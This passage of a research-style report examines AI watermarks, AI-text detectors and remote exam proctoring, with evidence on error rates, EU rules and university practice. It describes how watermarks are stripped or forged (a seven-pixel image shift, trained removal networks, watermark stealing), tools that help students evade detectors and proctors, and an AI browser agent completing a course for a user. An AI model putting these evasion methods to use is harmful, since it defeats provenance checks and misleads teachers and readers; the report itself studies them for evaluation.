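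The most effective evasion also costs the most. Computing for Dhingra and Pruthi's agent cost about $1.70 per story with the base model and $0.06 without it. For each health answer, it cost $3.60 with the base model and $0.13 without. These figures exclude the hardware for running the base model. A 27-fold increase could make the method uneconomic for someone producing thousands of posts, but a student submitting one essay would hardly notice it.

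## Tests of watermark removal and the record of watermarks in use

A rewriter that hides the style of an AI assistant doesn't necessarily remove a watermark, because the signal lies in the model's choices among equally suitable words. The evader can't see which choices carry the watermark, so they have to change many. Several companies now watermark text in their products, and one has published figures on how much editing its watermark survives.

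### Editing and paraphrasing marked text

In October 2026 OpenAI released test results for textGrain, the watermark it is adding to some of its text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, and 17% after a quarter of the words change. If 100 of 1,000 short texts were AI texts edited this much and the rest were human, the detector would flag about 17 of the AI texts and 9 of the human ones.

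These results are much weaker than those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who in 2023 detected nearly all watermarked passages of the same length at a far stricter threshold. Their watermark pushed a small model fairly hard towards words on a "green list". A commercial model's text can probably carry only a weaker signal, since it is more predictable and the model's maker doesn't want to distort it.

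Longer texts offset some of the effect of editing. If textGrain's scores behave like *z* in the green-list scheme, the editing cut the average score from about 3.2 standard deviations above chance to about 1.4. An edited passage would then have to be about five times as long, or roughly 1,100 tokens, for the detector to catch 80% of passages again. This estimate is rough because some passages carry a much stronger mark than others.

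Older experiments showed the same pattern. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 follow-up by the green list's designers, people thoroughly rewrote watermarked text. The detector could still recognise it, needing 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to keep short runs of words from the original, which carry some of the signal. When GPT-3.5 did the paraphrasing, AUROC stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. Those results predate current models, which may keep fewer of the original phrases.

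Anthropic's own watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. According to the company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), light editing probably leaves some of the signal, while replacing every word removes it. Anthropic adds that a text rewritten so completely is arguably no longer AI-generated, but that is reasonable only if a person, rather than another model, did the rewriting.

### Forged marks

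A forger puts a company's watermark on text that the company's model didn't write. The aim might be to blame the company for a harmful message, or a student for cheating. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that forgery was possible. They counted which words a watermarked model favoured until they could approximate its green list. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev automated the attack in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. With less than $50 of queries, they learned enough about the rules of leading research schemes to forge and remove their marks. Later attackers forged marks designed to leave the model's word probabilities unchanged. This evidence all comes from research schemes, and the marks now in Claude and ChatGPT may be harder to copy.

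A forger can also change the meaning of a text that really is watermarked. Suppose a 400-word text has 260 green words, which gives a *z* of 6. If the scheme uses one earlier word to decide which words are green, replacing five words changes at most ten scores. At worst, *z* falls to 5, which is still above a threshold of 4, and five replacements are enough to insert a "not" or change a name. More robust watermarks make this problem worse because they survive more of the forger's changes.

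People can also watermark their own writing by accident. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format a draft could add an AI watermark to it. Anthropic points out that proofreading leaves nearly all of the author's words unchanged, so there may be too few corrections to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the whole text carries the mark. A positive result therefore means only that Claude probably processed the text, which falls far short of proving that a student cheated.

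### The image removal competition

Image watermarks had a larger public test in "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference in which teams tried to remove the marks without visibly damaging the pictures. Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions. Teams in the "beige-box" track knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used but not the settings, while those in the "black-box" track knew neither. The top five teams in each track removed the mark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping the quality high.

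*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods that won both tracks. Each track had 300 images, and the organisers set their detectors to a false positive rate of 0.1%. After the winners applied their methods, the detectors still found the watermark in 3.7% of the images in the beige-box track and 4.3% in the black-box track.

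The beige-box track used two watermarks, and the team attacked each differently:

- StegaStamp hides a string of bits in the picture. The team marked 1,000 images of their own twice, once with a random string and once with every bit of that string reversed. They trained a neural network to turn the first version into the second, which took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The network learned to disrupt the hidden string and leave the picture almost unchanged.
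- TreeRing hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The team moved each picture seven pixels sideways and filled the gap at the edge with the original pixels. This needed no training at all.

For the black-box images, they looked for traces of the unknown watermarks, sorted the images into four groups, and used an image generator to partly redraw each image with settings chosen for its group.

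The teams could check their results on the leaderboard up to five times a day, an advantage many evaders lack. The watermarks were variants of research schemes, so the results don't show how well Google's or OpenAI's image marks would resist removal. Still, the seven-pixel shift shows that some marks are vulnerable to very simple changes.

Francati and colleagues, who erased another research watermark by cropping and resizing, argue that watermarks are easier to remove from images than from text. Removing a text mark usually takes extensive edits that alter the content, while one routine operation can remove an image mark with no obvious effect. Some image marks do survive cropping. The 2023 paper on Stable Signature reported that the scheme still identified more than 90% of images after nine-tenths of the picture was cropped away. Designers can prepare for cropping, but it is much harder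 to prepare for every attack that a motivated team might try.

### The live test in Gemini

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested whether users notice a text watermark. Google sent part of the traffic of Gemini, its chatbot, to a model that used SynthID-Text and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the model without the watermark. Across about 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference. In a controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

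This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't notice any loss of quality from the mark. But a thumbs-up is a crude measure, and a user may not spot a small error in an answer. The live test also couldn't measure how much of the text would still be detectable after users had edited it or pasted it into their own documents. And we can't tell from ratings of individual answers whether people would choose a chatbot they knew was marking its text, which is what a provider worries about.

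### Who marks what

Google embeds SynthID watermarks in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text only in 2026, and they do it differently:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text in its own apps | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Text supplied to other companies' software | Marked | Marked if the customer opts in |
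| Who can test text | Approved organisations | Researchers first |
| Images | Signed metadata | Signed metadata and a SynthID watermark |

Signed metadata is a tamper-evident record, attached to a file, of where the file came from. Anyone can read it with free software, but it disappears if someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that support text marking. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The company offers its text detector privately to groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own output. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes narrower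 coverage, limited to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with an option for API customers anywhere.

Each key detects only its owner's watermark. A teacher with access to Anthropic's detector could not use it to identify an essay from ChatGPT, and would have to run a separate test for every provider. Most teachers have no access to any detector. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that the law is supposed to give people clear information but relies on detectors that most of them can't use. Limited access does help defenders in one way, because an evader who can't run the test doesn't know when they have edited enough to remove the watermark.

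Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the biggest gap in watermark coverage. The software that picks each word usually adds the watermark, and a user who runs that software can delete the step. Researchers have tried building the watermark into the model's weights instead. In one test, an attacker who altered the weights could halve the detection rate only by reducing the text's quality score to 0 out of 100. But a user can also retrain a downloaded model, which may remove the watermark with less damage. China has required machine-readable marks on AI output distributed in the country since September 2025, but such a rule has little effect on someone running a downloaded model at home.

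### Why a provider may prefer not to mark

A watermark mostly benefits people other than the user, such as teachers, editors and readers. The user gains little and may fear exposure, so a provider that watermarks its text risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Each provider might therefore be willing to watermark only if all the others did.

In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release a text watermark that had been ready for about a year. The watermark was 99.9% accurate in internal tests, though this figure isn't comparable with textGrain's 80% on short passages. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it marked their text. OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to competition, saying that users could remove the mark by translating the text or rewording it with another model, and that marking might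 stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write.

The same worry returned when Anthropic announced its mark in August 2026. TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* covered a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". Both the survey and the prediction concern what users might do. People often say they will leave a service and then stay, so a provider's actual loss could be much smaller than 30%.

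OpenAI changed course because of the EU's AI Act. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which the company published in October 2026, presents textGrain as a response to the act and still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. By marking ChatGPT text only in the EU, OpenAI avoids most of the competitive risk elsewhere. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. People outside the EU who want unmarked text from a leading chatbot can therefore choose ChatGPT over Claude.

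### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect them as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt.

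The article requires methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". It sets no minimum detection rate and lets providers take costs and the state of the art into account. A mark that can be detected in 17% of edited passages might therefore comply if nobody can do much better at a reasonable cost.

Signatories to the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, combine signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If a screenshot strips the metadata from a picture, the watermark may survive. Text benefits much less from this combination, because pasting a paragraph into an email removes any metadata and leaves only the watermark. The code's drafters also set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, for marking text.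 Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than that, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). The threshold also excludes the texts in which a watermark would be hardest to detect.

### Removal or missing coverage

The results for text watermarks match the theory well. Editing weakens the signal, longer passages strengthen it again, and predictable text such as computer code carries little of it. These effects matter little to most evaders, because finding a model that doesn't watermark its text is easier than finding a way to remove a watermark.

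OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison between editing a text and switching to an unmarked model. If all AI texts were 200 tokens long, came from marked models and went unedited, the detector would catch 80% of them. If half the writers switched to an unmarked model, it would catch about 40%. For editing to lower the rate that far, more than 60% of writers would have to change a quarter of their words. The difference grows with longer texts, since the mark survives more editing while switching works just as well.

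Models that don't watermark their text also make removal easier, since someone can use a good one to reword a whole marked text at once. For text, the lack of watermarks in these models is therefore a bigger problem at present than removal. Restricted access to the detectors adds to the problem, because a teacher who can't test for a watermark can't use it to catch anyone.

For images the balance is less clear. Unmarked image generators are also free to download, but the competition showed that skilled teams can strip nearly all the marks from a set of images, and that a small shift is enough to remove some watermarks. Wider coverage would help identify images that people share without trying to hide their origin, but it would do much less against someone determined to deceive.

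## Records of AI detectors in use

Few teachers can test an essay for a watermark, so schools and universities mostly use detectors that don't need one. Many use the detector from Turnitin, the company that already supplied their plagiarism checker. School and university records can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows which students used AI, but they are the best evidence of what happens when a flag can lead to punishment.

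### Universities that dropped detectors or kept them

In February 2026 Washington State University (WSU) cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector and kept the plagiarism checker. The vice provost, Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, gave instructors three reasons:

- In fall 2024 Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments at WSU. At a false positive rate of 1%, the low end of the range Turnitin claims, it would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them.
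- Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of hearing-board cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence.
- Only instructors could see the results, so students had no chance to raise a problem before an accusation.

The first figure was calculated from the company's claimed rate, and it is slightly too high because it treats every assessment as human-written. *Detectors Out* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt University made the same calculation when it switched the detector off in 2023, and got 750 wrongly flagged papers out of 75,000. Neither number is evidence of how often Turnitin errs. The hearing figure describes actual outcomes, but "not responsible" means only that the university lacked proof, so some of those students may have used AI.

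Davis lists six other research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. Yale has disabled it, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer one. Capilano University (2026) ended its whole Turnitin licence, partly to save money and partly because of concerns about privacy, equity and how well the software works now that students have generative AI.

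Other institutions still use AI detectors. The California State University system spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's in 2025, according to Local News Matters. In a 2025 national survey of US public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, 43% said they used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them (Fortune, 2026). Some WSU staff objected to losing their detector. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the WSU Faculty Senate's forum, the writer complained that the cancellation came mid-semester without warning, and that unauthorised AI use was a particular problem in online and writing-heavy courses.

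Detectors can also give conflicting results for the same paper. CT Mirror (2026) describes court records in which Turnitin's detector classified a student's entire paper as AI-generated, while the student, Newby, contended that two other detectors had classified it as human-written. Those two results are weak evidence too, since a student can try many detectors and report only the favourable results.

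### Flags on published writing

In two prominent academic cases from 2026, people whose writing was flagged by a detector confirmed that they had used AI. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Berkeley's student newspaper ran a mathematics professor's opinion piece through Pangram, which classified 33% of it as AI-generated. The professor said she had used AI only to help edit it. In October the provost of Dartmouth College resigned after a detector flagged some of his published writing. He acknowledged using a language model to help him write but said it had not replaced his own research or judgement.

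The detectors were apparently right that AI had contributed. The dispute was over how much AI help is acceptable, and Palmer found no agreement among academics. A detector's percentage can't settle this, because it doesn't show who supplied the ideas.

A case from publishing is harder to resolve because the author denies using AI at all. In October 2026 a Zimbabwean writer won the $13,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story, almost all of which Pangram flagged as AI-generated. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) contrasts his denial with the company's claim of one false positive in 24,000 cases. If that rate applied to literary fiction by African writers, a false flag would be very unlikely. But it is an average over the company's own test documents, which may include little such writing.

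Publishers now use Pangram to vet manuscripts and have added strict clauses on AI to book contracts. Many writers doubt these will work, because the clauses depend on authors telling the truth.

### Flag rates before and after ChatGPT

Writing from before ChatGPT gives researchers a way to check detectors in the field, since almost any flag on it must be wrong. GPTZero, like Pangram, flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in the study by Karr and colleagues. With no errors in a sample of that size, the true false positive rate for such abstracts is probably below 1%. GPTZero flagged 8.9% of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, fewer than Pangram did, and both detectors' rates varied widely between disciplines:

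| Discipline | Recent abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 83 | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 79 | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 79 | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Karr and colleagues suggest that style contributes to the gap between disciplines, because abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores. But style can't explain the whole gap, since theologians presumably also used long words in 2013, and the detectors flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period. Even if the false positive rate for theology were 4%, about the highest rate consistent with that result, only about 3 of Pangram's 21 recent theology flags would be wrong.

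Most of the recent flags therefore probably reflect real AI use, unless human writing has itself changed. Academics who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write like it, and Ren and colleagues' simulation suggested that detectors trained on older writing do worse on newer human text. A flag on any one recent abstract is therefore evidence, but not proof, of AI use.

University applications show a much larger rise. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. By 2025, 56% of applicants were submitting at least one essay that it classified with high confidence as AI-written, although all had signed a statement that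 they had not used AI.

The early cycles are a demanding test because each applicant submitted five essays. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per essay would have flagged about 5% of applicants at least once. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but they found similar results with Pangram.

The admissions office didn't use a detector, but AI use seems to have counted against applicants. After adjusting for many other differences between applicants, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, five admissions officers rated how likely essays were to be AI-written. Their AUROC was 0.70, far below that of commercial detectors. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays the officers suspected were AI-written.

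This is a reasonable argument for keeping good detectors, because staff at a university that switches its detector off will still suspect students of using AI, and they may be wrong more often than the software.

### Non-native writers and other groups

Critics of detectors still cite the 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of essays by non-native English writers. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) both cite it. The result was a serious warning about the detectors of early 2023, but it doesn't show how often detectors on sale now make this mistake.

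*Style as a Confound*, which tested 13 freely available detectors on academic and admissions documents by non-native writers, found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. These rates come from 104,752 documents written between 2018 and 2022. Five of the detectors show the range:

| Detector | Original wrongly flagged | Professionally edited version wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
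| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Binoculars' result shows that non-native academic writing doesn't inevitably cause false positives. The highest false positive rates may reflect the choice of threshold more than the detectors' ability to tell texts apart. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. In *Who Writes What* (2025), which used a different collection of texts, the older detector GLTR had a false positive rate of 99.3% at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.05% at 0.95.

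The study also can't measure bias against non-native writers directly, because it has no native writers for comparison. Professional editing made MAGE less likely to falsely flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to, so writers can't tell whether editing will help them avoid a false flag unless they know which detector the reader will use. The study included no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

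Isley and colleagues' data offer better evidence on a current commercial detector. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English-language test, so bias probably doesn't explain the gap. International applicants probably used AI more, perhaps because people writing in a second language have more to gain from it.

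Evidence on other groups is more limited. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested a detector built for GPT-2 text on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The gap is small, the detector is old, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-generated. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found considerable false positives across a broad set of detectors, which also flagged liberal political posts more often than conservative ones. Social media posts tend to be short, so error rates may be much higher on them than on essays.

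### How writers changed their behaviour

Surveys suggest that few students hand in raw chatbot text. YouGov polled 1,027 British students in mid-2025, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'*. Three per cent admitted submitting graded work written entirely by AI without editing it, while 8% said they had edited such work before submitting it. Some may have edited only to improve the work, but tests on unedited AI text still don't represent most of the AI-written work these students reported submitting.

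Some of the editing is meant to evade detection. Pangram's *How Students Try to Avoid AI Detection* (2025) describes students who add grammatical errors, delete words and rephrase whole paragraphs until the text passes free detectors. The company remarks that the students could probably have written the essay in the same time. Humanizers remove most of that work, and TikTok and YouTube are full of videos promoting them, according to *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star.

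Many honest students worry about detectors as well. In a survey of nearly 700 college students, summarised by Briefly, almost three-quarters were at least moderately concerned about a false accusation, and more than 40% called it a major concern. Only about 5% said they often or always used AI to generate a full assignment. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found that students in the Reddit communities it examined discussed detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%), and that some students feared future false flags.

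This fear can change how people write. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* describes Brittany Carr, a student at Liberty University who had faced such an accusation. She ran all her work through Grammarly's detector and changed every highlighted passage until the detector classified the whole text as human. "I'm writing just so that I don't flag those AI detectors," she said. Alex Kirshner, a professional writer, wrote in *Slate* that he checks his drafts with Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that they pass.

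How a writer can avoid being flagged depends on the detector. A perplexity test is more likely to flag plain, predictable prose, so richer vocabulary helps. Karr and colleagues found that scores from Pangram and GPTZero, by contrast, tended to rise with long words and academic vocabulary. This gives a writer worried about being flagged a reason to simplify, but it doesn't prove that simpler prose lowers the score of a human text, because the analysis mixed human abstracts with AI rewrites.

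Pre-checking also makes a clean result less informative, because honest students and evaders can both test a draft, reword it and test again. Companies profit from both groups. The Star reports that honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools to check their work. Grammarly offers professors a tool for spotting AI misconduct and offers students a humanizer. GPTZero can also write a full paper with citations, according to Constantin's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (2026).

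### Evidence from the writing process

Because finished text is easy to disguise, many teachers now look at how a student produced it. Google Docs and Microsoft Word can keep a version history, which shows how a document grew. A keystroke log records each key press and when it happened. If 1,000 words appear in a document at once just before the deadline, the student may have pasted them from a chatbot. Grammarly's tool for professors automates this check.

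A version history can also protect students, because a student accused on the basis of a detector's score can show weeks of drafts instead of having only their word. Some students also record their screens for hours while doing homework, according to The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025). But if an honest student wrote on paper or in another program and then pasted in the final text, it would appear in the history all at once, just as a chatbot's text would if pasted in.

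Evaders responded with autotypers, programs that enter AI text into a document at about the speed of a person typing and add fake typos, deletions and revisions. Dripwriter advertises "believable typos and fixes" and keeps typing while the student is away. Another, Duey.ai, promises that "The document looks like you wrote it." The developer of a third, Typeflo, was a teenager, which suggests that these tools don't take much money or expertise to build. He took Typeflo down after *The New York Times* contacted his father.

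Goldbach, whose company sells software for documenting the writing process, argues that a record of drafts is the one thing a paraphrasing tool can't fake. In a real history, he says, an early draft may be confused and a later one may rebuild the argument from scratch. Simulated typos and pauses don't reproduce those changes, so a teacher who reads the drafts has a better chance of spotting a fake than a program that only checks for pasted text. Still, a student could ask a language model for a series of gradually improving drafts and have an autotyper enter them in order. The reporting on autotypers includes no measurements of how often teachers or software catch them.

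Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's parent company, calls the race between detection and evasion "a dead end" and wants teachers to accept that people will write most future texts with AI. Her company sells tools to both sides, but England's higher education regulator is also pessimistic about detection. In November 2026, the regulator and Advance HE, a higher education charity, published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach, the research concluded that students could frequently use AI "in ways that cannot be reliably detected". This finding is based on opinions, so it doesn't measure how often detection fails.

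### How false accusations limit detection

A detector that scans every assignment has many chances to make a mistake. The table applies three false positive rates to the assessments WSU scanned in one term and to the 40 pieces of work an honest student might submit during a degree. The calculations assume that people wrote all the work and that errors are independent.

| False positive rate | False flags among 148,547 assessments | Chance of at least one false flag in 40 pieces of work |
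|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,485 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 149 | 4% |
| 1 in 24,000 | 6 | 0.2% |

Detectors are likely to make repeated errors on students whose writing style resembles an AI system's, so the risk for these students would be higher than the table shows, and the risk for most others would be lower.

The bottom row uses the rate Pangram claims for version 4. The field data don't include enough human writing to confirm a rate that low, but they support the claim that the best detectors rarely flag unaided human prose. The universities' decisions mostly concerned Turnitin, which neither Karr and colleagues nor Isley and colleagues tested, so those decisions are limited evidence against the best detectors. The objection that a university would falsely accuse more than a thousand students a term does not hold at Pangram's claimed rate.

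That error rate covers only human writing done without AI help. Many students use AI to polish their own drafts, and Pangram flagged most of Karr and colleagues' AI-polished abstracts. A hearing board also can't tell from the score whether a case is one of the rare errors, and a student who did nothing wrong may have no way to prove it.

Universities therefore set a strict threshold for flagging, which lets more AI work through, and require more than a flag to convict a student. WSU already refused to accept a detector's result as the only evidence, and Davis confirmed that it would keep refusing. If a detector flagged 90% of AI essays but instructors found other evidence in only a third of those cases, only 30% of the AI essays could lead to a finding against the student. Under this rule, an evader who is flagged can still escape a finding by leaving no other evidence, such as an invented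 reference or a suspicious version history.

Increasing the detection rate from 90% to 99% would raise the share of provable cases only from 30% to 33%, so better software would help much less than better supporting evidence. Davis asks instructors to redesign assessments so that students complete some of the work under secure conditions.

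## Exam and interview proctoring and its circumvention

Secure conditions require someone or something to watch the candidate. Proctoring used to involve staff walking around an exam hall. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many universities and testing bodies let candidates sit exams at home and watched them through webcams. A proctor has more evidence than an essay detector, because the proctor sees the candidate at work as well as the finished answers. But at home the candidate chooses the room and controls the computer.

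### What a remote proctor watches

Some services employ people to watch live, among them ProctorU and ProctorExam, according to UKrant's *Proctoring, rescheduling, or essays*. Others record the session and use software to pick out suspicious moments. Proctorio, an extension for the Chrome browser, works in this second way. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, tested it at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and found weaknesses in most of what it monitors:

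| What the software monitors | What it treats as suspicious | Weakness in the Twente test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A second face, an empty chair | Nobody could see below the student's chest, and scans of the room were often blurry |
| Gaze | Unusual head and eye movement | Students working on paper also looked away |
| Sound | Unusual noise | Outside noise caused flags, while cheaters' voice calls did not |
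| Screen and keyboard | Leaving the exam window, copying and pasting | The software missed programs running outside the browser |

Proctorio also scans identity cards, though some scans were too unclear for reviewers to recognise the student. Ad Valvas, the newspaper of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reports that Proctorio can see which websites students visit and which files they download during an exam.

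The software measures how far each student's behaviour departs from the group average and combines the results into a suspicion score from 0 to 100. By default, a score of up to 35 counts as low and 60 or more as high. Teachers can give some signals more weight than others. A staff member then watches the recording, and an exam board decides whether the evidence proves misconduct. A cheater can therefore escape by behaving normally enough to get a low score, by satisfying the reviewer, or by leaving too little evidence for the board.

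### From second devices to AI agents

The simplest defence is a locked-down browser, which stops the candidate from opening other tabs or programs during the test. Staff at Twente tried two locked-down testing systems in 2016 and 2017 and found many ways around both. A candidate can also use a phone instead. UKrant reports that the exam board at the University of Groningen punished 47 students who had texted each other during a microeconomics exam.

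Those students depended on one another for answers. A student who uses a chatbot doesn't need other students' help, so there is no accomplice who might be caught or confess. A student at the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) told the *Financial Times* that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*.

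In 2025, candidates began getting hidden help on their own screens. Roy Lee, a student at Columbia University, released Interview Coder, which reads the question in a remote programming interview and displays an answer in a window that the interviewer can't see over an ordinary video call. Columbia suspended him. He then co-founded Cluely, which offered similar help in meetings, sales calls and exams under the slogan "cheat on everything". Candidates who read from such a window keep looking at the screen, so gaze tracking has less to detect than when they glance down at a phone.

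AI agents can replace the student altogether. In October 2025 a user of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, posted a video of it working through a course on Coursera, an online learning platform. The head of Perplexity, which makes Comet, replied, "Absolutely don't do this." Nobody supervises the videos, quizzes and short written tasks that make up many online courses, so there may be no camera to evade. A supervised final exam would still test whether the student had learned anything, but only if it counted for enough of the grade.

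### The Twente experiment

Records of real exams can't show how many cheaters a proctor misses, so Bergmans and colleagues told some students to cheat in a mock exam. They paid 30 volunteers from the 720 students on the university's bachelor's programme in computer science to sit the exam, which covered a first-year course they had already taken. They asked 19 to behave as usual, five to act nervously, and six to cheat by methods of their own choosing. They asked these six to concentrate on technical methods because an earlier informal test had suggested that Proctorio could hardly ever detect cheat sheets. One of the six used paper notes and a phone anyway.

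Proctorio gave no high suspicion scores to the six cheaters or the 24 honest students, even those acting nervously. At the default settings, the cheaters' scores ranged from 13 to 48. The highest score in the group, 51, belonged to an honest student, so lowering the threshold would have flagged that student before any cheater.

Universities can also rank the recordings by score and review the most suspicious. Another Dutch university recommends checking the top 20%. Only one of the six cheaters was in that group, about as many as random selection would have caught. Knowing who had cheated and how, Bergmans and colleagues then tried to design settings that would expose each cheater, but three of the six did not reach the top 20% under any combination. The recordings apparently contained no evidence against these three in a form that the software measured.

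Six staff members also reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated. They caught one cheater, whom the software had locked out several times for trying to switch screens, and wrongly suspected one honest student. They found watching whole recordings so boring that they began skipping to the moments the software had highlighted, so they partly inherited its mistakes.

With only six cheaters, the results are imprecise. Software that catches 39% of such cheaters would still miss all six about one time in twenty, and the reviewers' true detection rate could be above half. The six cheaters also weren't independent tests of the software, because they knew each other's identities, could share ideas and mostly chose similar methods. Computer science students are better than most people at this kind of cheating, and the volunteers had nothing to lose if caught. The experiment is good evidence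 that skilled cheaters could beat this version of Proctorio, but it can't show what share of ordinary cheaters would.

The results for honest students are just as uncertain. Zero false flags among 24 students is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 12%. The reviewers wrongly suspected only one honest student, but if their rates held in an exam where 50 of 1,000 candidates cheated, they would correctly suspect about 8 cheaters and wrongly suspect about 40 honest candidates.

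A Proctorio spokesperson responded by citing three other studies of online proctoring with larger samples from several disciplines, according to a *Motherboard* report excerpted on Downes.ca. A larger sample would answer the objection about precision, but researchers also need to know who cheated to measure the detection rate, as they did in this study.

### Scores with and without a proctor

Proctoring could work even if it catches almost nobody, as long as candidates believe it might catch them. Most of the Twente students thought it would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, though they accept that it stops the crudest methods, such as two students sitting together and openly working on the answers.

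Researchers can look for this deterrent effect by comparing scores. Bergmans and colleagues summarise several comparisons, all from before ChatGPT:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| No proctor or online proctoring, 147 students of medical terminology | 14% higher without a proctor |
| No proctor or webcam proctoring, two groups | 3% higher without a proctor |
| No proctor or a live proctor in the room, microeconomics | 11% to 15% higher without a proctor |
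| No proctor or online proctoring, microeconomics | 0.8% to 5% higher without a proctor |
| Online proctoring or a test centre, more than 14,000 candidates | Largely overlapping scores |

*Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) compared two online courses before and after webcam recording began in 2018. Average exam scores fell by 10% to 20%. Since the courses stayed the same, the drop suggests that many students had been cheating and that the camera stopped some of them.

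A gap in scores doesn't directly measure cheating, however. The study that reported the 3% result attributed it to anxiety about being watched. Proctoring can also change who finishes the test. In an experiment with 295 people, 30% of those assigned to proctoring withdrew, compared with 19% of the others. If the people who left had planned to cheat, proctoring deterred them, but if they merely disliked the camera, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

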